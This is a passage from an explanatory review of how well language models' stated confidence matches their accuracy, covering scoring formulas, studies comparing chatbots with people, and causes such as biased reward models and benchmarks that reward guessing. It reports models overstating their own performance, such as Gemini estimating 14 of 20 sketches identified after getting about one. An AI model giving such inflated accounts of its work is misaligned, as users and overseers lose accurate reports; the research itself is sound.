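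P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Points where confidence equals accuracy lie on the diagonal. This model is overconfident at 90% confidence, where its accuracy is only 67% and the point falls below the diagonal. At 60% confidence its accuracy is 75%, so the point lies above the diagonal and the model is underconfident.

Signed overconfidence ignores the bins and compares the two averages:

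overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy.

Mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by 8 percentage points. If accuracy were higher than mean confidence, the model would be underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the bins, ignoring their signs. If w is the share of answers in a bin, a their accuracy and c their mean confidence, then

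ECE = Σ w × |a − c|.

The 90% bin contributes 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14 and the 60% bin contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so the ECE is 0.20, or 20 points. This is larger than the 8 points of signed overconfidence because ECE adds the two errors, while signed overconfidence subtracts the underconfidence in the 60% bin from the overconfidence in the 90% bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer it takes the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and averages the squared differences over n answers:

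Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)².

Each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 0.36 = 2.50, which divided by the 10 answers gives a score of 0.25. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would also have scored 0.25.

Because the Brier score squares the error, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term, q(1 − q), depends only on how hard the question is for the model, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

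Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie).

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means no separation. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 4 pairs, lower in 6, and the same in 11. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (4 + 5.5) / 21 = 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

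Two other models might get the same seven questions right. One assigns 70% confidence to every answer, while the other assigns 80% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one.

| Measure | The ten-question model | Always 70% | 80% if right, 50% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 78% | 70% | 71% |
| Overconfidence | 8 points | 0 | 1 point |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
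| AUROC | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model that always gives 70% confidence has a perfect ECE, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The third model has the worst ECE, yet a user who checked every answer with confidence below 60% would catch all three mistakes.

A formula from weather forecasting explains why the Brier score ranks the third model first. With A for overall accuracy, and all answers in a bin at the same confidence,

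Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − A)² + A(1 − A).

The first term is calibration error, calculated with squares instead of the absolute values used in ECE. The second, called resolution, is larger when accuracy differs more between bins. The third is 0.21 for all three models. For the ten-question model, the sum is 0.042 − 0.002 + 0.21 = 0.25, so its confidence adds calibration error and provides almost no information. Constant 70% confidence makes the first two terms zero, so the sum is 0.21.

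AUROC can't show whether confidence figures are too high or too low, since halving all of them would leave it unchanged. Steyvers and Peters also warn that it can rise simply because a model has become more accurate. They say that meta-d′, a measure from the psychology of perception, corrects for this.

### Confidence in a numerical estimate

Some questions call for a number, such as the share of patients who will respond to a drug. A model can then give a confidence interval, a range that it states has, say, a 99% chance of containing the true value. Coverage is the share of intervals that do contain it:

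coverage = (intervals containing the true value) / (all intervals).

A model is overconfident if its coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true answer, is below the stated confidence level. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small models of the time for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's coverage was almost the same whether the researchers asked for 90% intervals (63%) or 99% intervals (64%).

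A model could reach full coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges, so researchers also need a measure that takes account of width. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), for example, reports that more reasoning effort widened models' intervals without significantly improving their coverage. Epstein and colleagues used the Winkler score. For an interval from L to U, with the true value a distance d outside it (0 if inside),

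Winkler score = (U − L) + (2/α) × d,

where α is the permitted error rate, 0.01 for a 99% interval. Lower is better. The pennies question has an answer of about 10¹³, and the researchers scored the exponent, 13. An interval from 10 to 12 is only 2 wide but misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 200 = 202. An interval from 8 to 15 scores 7.

### Where the scores mislead

ECE depends on how the answers are divided into bins. If a researcher put all ten answers from the example into one bin from 50% to 100%, the errors would partly cancel and the ECE would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. Dai and Wang calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of general-knowledge questions in two ways, using the same answers and confidence figures. They got 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. The clustering of confidence figures on a few round numbers makes ECE more sensitive to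 the choice of bins, because moving one boundary can shift a large share of the answers. Michael and colleagues put answers with exactly 100% confidence in a separate bin.

Using too many bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states about 70% confidence in each answer, and the bins are so narrow that each contains one answer. The gap is about 30 points for a right answer and 70 for a wrong one. Since about 70% of the answers are right, the average gap is about 42 points, even though the model's true calibration error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of answers. With any number of bins, a single answer can change ECE substantially when the sample is small. For example, one more right answer at 90% would halve the ten-question model's ECE to 0.10.

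ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. An ECE of 0.20 could come from a model that is always 20 points too confident or one that is always 20 points too hesitant, and a doctor would want to respond differently to each. Reporting signed overconfidence alongside ECE shows the direction of the error.

Low ECE with uninformative confidence also occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement on 842 questions, after adjusting both to fit accuracy on other questions. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.033 against 0.068), mostly because it stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so anyone choosing by ECE would have picked the measure that was worse at finding mistakes.

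Another difficulty is that stated confidence may depend on how the prompt asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models to express confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. The correlation between the numbers and the labels was only 0.13. In the third format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is better than passing whenever p is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

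These were small models, and larger ones may be more stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed fairly stable when researchers changed the scale or a few words of the request, but was less stable in models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Here too, word labels disrupted stated confidence more than changes of scale did. So a result from one prompt may hold after a light rewording but not after a change of format.

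How researchers handle missing answers can also change a score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. Michael and colleagues dropped unusable replies and kept only questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of 230 logic questions from a law school admission test.

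Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark but unlike ordinary use. The options let a model eliminate wrong answers or guess. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on one day's news questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Accuracy was lower in free text, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o mini. If a model's accuracy falls by 15 points and its confidence stays the same, its overconfidence rises by 15 points. A multiple-choice test can't show whether confidence does stay the same in free text.

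### Why these scores miss a broad summary

Every formula above uses a confidence figure and an outcome, but not the source text. If a grader marks "dulaglutide is effective in youths with type 2 diabetes" as true, the claim counts as correct even if the trial supported only a narrower one.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still overgeneralise, even if researchers count a summary as right only when its claims are no broader than the source's. For example, a model that broadens the claims in 80 of 100 summaries, and gives each of the 100 a 20% chance of being faithful, has an ECE of 0. Measuring confidence by agreement between samples can be even more misleading. If a model changes "was effective" to "is effective" in all 50 samples, agreement is 100%, which looks like strong support for the broader claim.

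A measure of overgeneralisation therefore has to start from the source. For each pair of texts, a coder records whether the summary broadened the claim, narrowed it or left its scope alone. Two scores follow:

net broadening = (broadened − narrowed) / all pairs

total change = (broadened + narrowed) / all pairs.

Net broadening resembles signed overconfidence, and total change resembles ECE because neither total change nor ECE shows direction. Across Peters and Chin-Yee's 100 medical abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 22 broad conclusions and removed 2, so net broadening was 20% (22 minus 2) and total change was 24% (22 plus 2). A fair comparison between models also requires the same source texts.

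As in that study, the coders need clear rules, and at least two people should apply them independently. The formula for Cohen's kappa, the usual check on their agreement, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each label 80% of summaries as broad and give the same label to 90% of all summaries. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% by chance alone, so the raw 90% overstates how reliable the coding rules are. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and here it is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

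## Are models more overconfident than people?

People also tend to overestimate how often they are right, so a model's overconfidence may be no worse than that of the person it replaces. Few studies have given people and models the same questions, and their findings depend on how overconfidence is measured. In most of these tests, models overestimated their results by more than people did on average. But individual people's estimates were often far too high or far too low, so a typical chatbot's estimate could still be closer to its true result than a typical person's.

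### Chatbots and people on five tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison. Between November 2023 and March 2025, it gave American volunteers and chatbots the same five tasks, using whichever version of each chatbot was free at the time.

- **Football:** Over ten weeks, 502 people predicted the winners of one week's National Football League games each. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made predictions once a week.
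- **Oscars:** On the day before the 2024 ceremony, 106 people picked the winners of nine awards with five nominees each. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did so 15 times each.
- **Drawings:** 164 people had 15 seconds per sketch to guess what 20 quick sketches showed. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the task 30 times each.
- **General trivia:** 110 people answered 22 questions with two options, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered them 100 times each.
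- **University trivia:** Another 110 people answered 30 questions with two options about an unnamed university, based on data that was not online. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered them 100 times each.

Participants gave their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. In the last three tasks, they also estimated their score before the main round, after a short practice round. They received no feedback during the main round, so people could revise their estimates only from their experience of the task.

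The table shows overconfidence in percentage points, calculated from the average scores and estimates. Where there are two numbers, the first uses the estimate made before the task and the second uses the one made after.

| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | −2 | +1 | +9 | – | – |
| Oscars | +7 | +7 | 0 | – | – |
| Drawings | +4, +2 | +4, +18 | +46, +67 | – | – |
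| General trivia | −2, −8 | +15, +15 | +22, +30 | −9, −5 | +7, +2 |
| University trivia | +8, +4 | +21, +22 | +4, +12 | −1, +3 | +13, +11 |

The most extreme result came from the drawings, where Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of the 20 sketches, identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT and people did about equally well, with average scores of 12.50 and 12.38, but ChatGPT raised its estimate afterwards from 13.23 to 16.07, while people lowered theirs from 13.10 to 12.87.

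In all three tasks that had an estimate from beforehand, people lowered their average estimate afterward. Among the models, only Claude Haiku did so consistently. The lower estimate was not always more accurate. On general trivia, people's first estimate of 11.15 was close to their score of 11.52, but their second was 9.69, below the 11 expected from guessing.

Some results favoured the models. ChatGPT picked 66.4% of football winners correctly and estimated its accuracy at 67.1%. Its weekly estimates were off by 9 points on average, compared with 16 for a typical person. This seems to be because ChatGPT gave almost the same estimate every week, while people's estimates varied widely. Luck alone moves a week's score by about 10 points, so a constant estimate near the long-run average does well. On the Oscars, Gemini got 6.13 awards right on average and estimated the same number.

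### Why the choice of score changes the answer

Cash and colleagues compared models with people on calibration error, which here means the gap between a participant's estimated and true scores, whether the estimate was too high or too low. Models had lower error than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about the same in 4 and higher in 7. The researchers concluded that models were perhaps slightly more accurate than people at estimating their overall performance.

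The two Claude models account for much of that advantage. They did better than people in all eight of their comparisons, although one difference was only marginally significant. ChatGPT and Bard or Gemini did better in five, the same in four and worse in seven.

Models compare less well with people on signed overconfidence. After the task, the average model estimate exceeded the true score by more than people's did in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task. Some of those differences are small, and this count doesn't test whether they could be due to chance. The two measures can also disagree. On university trivia, Claude Haiku's estimate beforehand was 13 points too high on average, compared with 8 for people. But its typical error was smaller, at about 4 questions compared with nearly 5, because many people's estimates were far too low and others' were far too high.

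Someone relying on a single adviser would care about the typical size of that adviser's errors. When thousands of people in a hospital or bank consult the same chatbot, the direction of the errors matters more, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

Neither people nor models were generally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. On football, AUROC, which measures this and is 0.5 at chance, was 0.52 for people and 0.55 for ChatGPT. On university trivia, every group scored between 0.52 and 0.58. Scores were higher on the drawings, at 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On the Oscars, ChatGPT scored 0.75 and people scored 0.58.

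These figures limit the value of advice Cash gave Bittel in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which was to ask a chatbot how confident it is about important questions and treat low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. That would have helped with ChatGPT's Oscar predictions but hardly at all with university trivia, where its AUROC was 0.54.

The researchers also chose tasks on which chatbots were likely to make mistakes. In the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Cash says that models would probably answer simple look-up questions, such as the capital of a country, correctly every time and be well calibrated on them. The results therefore apply to questions with real uncertainty, not to everything people ask a chatbot.

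### Hard questions and easy ones

Difficulty affects overconfidence in both people and models. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average confidence across six sets of questions was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

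That 9-point average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether a given answer was false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions, which were easy for them.

Logic and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, a test whose questions differ only in difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions range from easy, such as guessing within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, to very hard, such as guessing within one year for someone whose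 sex is the only clue.

The researchers could calculate the correct probability from US government life tables. For a guess k, a margin of r years and a person who has reached age a,

P(guess is within r years) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age a will live to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. If a guess has a 60% chance of being right according to the tables, and the model's stated confidence is 75%, the model is 15 points overconfident on that question. Unlike most calibration tests, LifeEval compares each stated probability with a known probability.

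| Margin | Average confidence | True probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

From the narrowest margin to the widest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46. Adjusting confidence too little can by itself produce a hard-easy effect in people or models, even if they aren't generally overconfident.

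An average such as 9 points depends heavily on the mix of questions. With more science trivia and fewer logic puzzles, the same 11 models would look less overconfident, or even underconfident. A developer can therefore make a model look better calibrated by choosing easier questions.

Some models lowered their confidence on harder questions much more than others did. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as questions became harder. A value of 1 means, roughly, that confidence did not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it fell as much as accuracy did. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a value of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had 0.053.

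No people took LifeEval, so the comparison with human judgment relies on earlier psychological research. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared the size of the effect more directly. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. All three models showed the human pattern, but their confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. GPT-4o got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 3 points, and 35% of expert chemistry questions right, with an ECE of 49 points.

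The human figures came from a 2008 study by the psychologists Moore and Healy. Xu and colleagues could not obtain that study's questions, so they gave the models other questions of varying difficulty. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from the questions.

Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on expert chemistry from 49 to 16 points by asking how many of ten questions it could answer, without asking for the answers. This fits Cash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's and Gemini's estimates were often higher after a task than before it. However, the method worsened calibration on some easy questions. Llama 3 got 90% of college biology questions right either way, but its ECE rose from 1 to 17 points because its estimates became too low.

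The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. A user who tells a chatbot to act as a leading cardiologist may therefore get more confident answers that are no more likely to be right.

Similarly, models' numerical ranges barely respond to the confidence level requested. Epstein and colleagues found that models' 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time, and coverage was roughly the same when they asked for 90%, 95% or 99.8% intervals.

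For GPT-4o mini, the researchers also built ranges from token probabilities. Those labelled 90% contained the answer 85% of the time, and those labelled 99% contained it 90% of the time. The ranges the model wrote out were therefore narrower than its token probabilities implied. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better on the same questions.

### The best models against one volunteer

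Most of the models in these studies are old. In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5. They compared the models with one volunteer, who could use the internet and had one minute for each of 200 questions.

The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. A well-calibrated answer to a question about such a fact is a guess with 25% confidence.

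| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The two best models and the volunteer had nearly the same Brier score. The gap of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either model. But the models reached that score partly by getting more answers right. If each had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.143. The volunteer's actual confidence figures improved these scores by 0.103 and Gemini's by 0.040, so the volunteer's were considerably more informative. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE in the study.

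This person may have been unusually good or bad at judging probabilities, so one person's result can't represent people in general. The range among models is better established. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the expected result of guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, scored worst by far. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily well calibrated, especially if it is small and cheap.

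### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

Many recent models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Studies disagree about whether this makes their confidence more accurate.

LifeEval gives the most favourable evidence. The five models sold as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their guesses were only slightly more likely to be right, with an average chance of 54.2% against 52.8% for the chat models. The difference was mostly in confidence, which averaged 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models.

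However, the reasoning models were also mostly larger or newer, and either difference could explain the result. LifeEval may also suit reasoning particularly well, because a model can work out the probability from information about life expectancy in its training text. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may have included the life tables.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Nel gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. All were settled after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, had the worst ECE, 0.395, and Nel concluded that reasoning harms calibration.

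Most of GPT-5.2's published ECE of 0.395 probably comes from a misunderstanding about which probability the model was giving. The prompt asked each model to answer yes or no and then give the probability that the outcome would be yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50. It was almost certainly giving its confidence in its own answer, so "no" with a figure of 90 meant a 90% chance of no. Nel's calculation would have treated this as a 90% chance of yes. GPT-5.2's average figure was 80%, while 40% of the questions ended in yes, and the difference is almost exactly the published ECE.

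A comparison of average confidence with accuracy avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

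All five models were still overconfident. The three that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning (Kimi-K2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3) were more overconfident than the other two. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The fairest test changes only the amount of reasoning, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did with GPT-5. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. Going from low to standard effort seems to have helped, but going from standard to high made no clear difference. ECE barely changed, at 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 respectively.

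However, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found that extra reasoning did not significantly improve the coverage of models' intervals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite results from the AbstentionBench benchmark showing that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

Reasoning may help most when a model can calculate the chance of being right, as in LifeEval, and less in forecasting, where a longer argument can make one outcome sound more convincing without adding information. Nel suggests something similar, but no study here has tested this explanation.

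### Forecasting success on unsolved problems

The most recent model in these studies was also one of the most overconfident, though its task was very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians and computer scientists asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved spaces. They told it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent almost three weeks in August 2026 trying to settle them, with access to the web and mathematical software.

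The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average forecast probability of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), which is a considerable achievement for open research problems but only a sixth of the number its forecasts implied.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
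| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. But they did help distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the probabilities to choose which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many the model will solve.

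The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The model kept only problems with an estimate of at least 50%, which tended to select those it had overestimated and leave out those it had underestimated. The problems were also extremely hard, and the hard-easy effect predicts large overconfidence on such questions. Khaitan and colleagues remark that mathematicians also misjudge which problems they can solve, sometimes spending years on one without success, but they did not collect forecasts from mathematicians for comparison.

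### Everyday answers without a confidence figure

Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot for a probability. In 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact examined the kind of answers they usually get. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

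Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several stated rules from one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

That last mistake is close to overgeneralisation, and it gives readers no sign of doubt, so someone in Scotland who reads a rule that applies only in England has no reason to check it. Full Fact didn't ask the chatbots for confidence figures, so its audit can't show how overconfident they were. It also didn't put the questions to people, such as advice workers, who might have made the same mistakes.

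In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document describing how it tested the model, Anthropic reports that hallucination (making false statements) is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But a model can make fewer false statements and remain just as overconfident. For example, if its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while its average confidence rises from 90% to 100%, it is still overconfident by 10 points. Users may also find the remaining errors harder to notice, because they will have learned to expect correct answers.

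### How far the human comparison goes

Only two of these studies had human participants. Cash and colleagues had nearly 1,000, but they were paid online volunteers who each did one task and could earn a few cents for accurate estimates. The other study had one volunteer. Xu and colleagues reused human results from 2008. Nel compared Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score of 0.227 with the 0.15 to 0.20 typical of expert human forecasters, but those forecasters had answered different questions, so the scores are not directly comparable.

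Running Claude Haiku 100 times measures its performance on that task precisely, but the runs are much more alike than 100 people would be, and they are weak evidence of how another model would perform. Cash and colleagues also note that their study compared average people with some of the best models available, and suggest that experts would make a fairer comparison.

Steyvers and Peters attribute some of the conflicting findings on models' confidence to the many ways of measuring it, and Nel's results show how much a misread number can matter. Across the studies, people and models both tended to be overconfident on difficult questions. The findings don't support a general ranking of people and models, because Claude Sonnet and Gemini often differed more from each other on the same trivia than either did from people.

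None of these studies asked people and models to summarise the same research and then say how likely each summary was to be correct. A doctor choosing between a colleague's account of a trial and a chatbot's would need that comparison, preferably between specialists and current models.

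## Why do models claim too much and sound too sure?

Most of the causes researchers have proposed would produce only one of the two faults. Training on human feedback could produce both, because raters may prefer answers that are confident and widely applicable, but experiments have so far linked it only to confidence.

| Proposed cause | Overgeneralised summaries | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
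| Models imitate broad claims in scientific writing | Yes | Little |
| Raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers | Plausible but untested | Yes |
| Tests give nothing for "I don't know" | Hardly | Yes |
| Models neglect the extremes of their own estimates | No | Only in numerical ranges |
| Models miss their errors or don't report them | Possibly | Yes |

### Imitating scientific prose

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Scientists often turn results from a sample into general claims, so a model may learn to do the same when it writes about research. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way models pick up gender and racial biases from text. They note that the models they retested kept overgeneralising, as expected if the habit was learned in training, but training on human feedback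 would also produce a stable habit.

Imitation alone doesn't easily explain the large differences between models or the effect of temperature. Developers train their models on broadly similar text, yet LLaMA 3.3 broadened about five times as many abstracts as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If imitation had made broad wording the most likely, a temperature of 0 should have made broad claims more common, but they became rarer. Training two copies of a small model, one on papers with broad claims and one on papers without them, would directly test whether imitation leads models to claim too much.

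Pretraining also seems to leave token probabilities fairly well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. If the model's high probabilities were generally too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the error. The paper also reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, a later stage that adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores.

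A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast such one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which don't cause unavoidable errors. Missing knowledge can't explain why a summary is broader than the abstract, though, because the abstract is in the prompt.

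### What human raters reward

In human-feedback training, developers often use the raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives the preferred answer a higher score. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. If R(A) is the score of the preferred answer and R(B) the score of the rejected one, the reward model learns by minimising

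loss = −log σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference in scores into a probability that A is the preferred answer. The formula contains no term for truth. If raters tend to choose the more confident of two answers, the reward model learns to score confidence itself.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models for this bias. The researchers made two copies of the same answer and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the copied answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores.

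Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after training on human preferences. On a set of common-sense questions, versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B gave a wide range of confidence scores before the training and mostly high scores after it. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves. The standard method generally raised accuracy but worsened ECE and AUROC. Using the same prompts with a reward model corrected for its bias gave better calibration than the standard method. Biased reward models were therefore a cause of the overconfidence in these small models.

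It is less clear how the reward models acquired the bias. Steyvers and Peters cite research in which human raters were biased against answers that express uncertainty. According to the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the problem gets worse when another language model grades the answers. But Leng and colleagues note that the usual training data for reward models rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so raters probably didn't directly teach the models to prefer a confidence score of 9 to a score of 2. The reward models may have learned a more general link between confident language and quality.

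Peters and Chin-Yee extend the explanation to summaries. Raters may find "Dulaglutide is effective" more helpful than a sentence with two doses and a 26-week limit, because it is simpler and seems to apply to more people. ChatGPT-4.5, which was a research preview when they tested it, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. They would expect this if its training for helpfulness was unfinished.

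That is weak evidence, because we can't tell from the word "preview" how much feedback training a model has had. The Claude models, which had also been through feedback training, overgeneralised least. A better test would give a reward model two summaries of one abstract that differ only in the scope of their claims, and compare their scores.

Peters and Chin-Yee also mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material damages a skill the model already had. To check this, researchers could have a model summarise the same abstracts before and after later training. If the later summaries made broader claims, the researchers would still need to find out whether forgetting or the raters' preferences caused the change.

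### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and 0 by declining. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if p is only one in a thousand.

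The researchers propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

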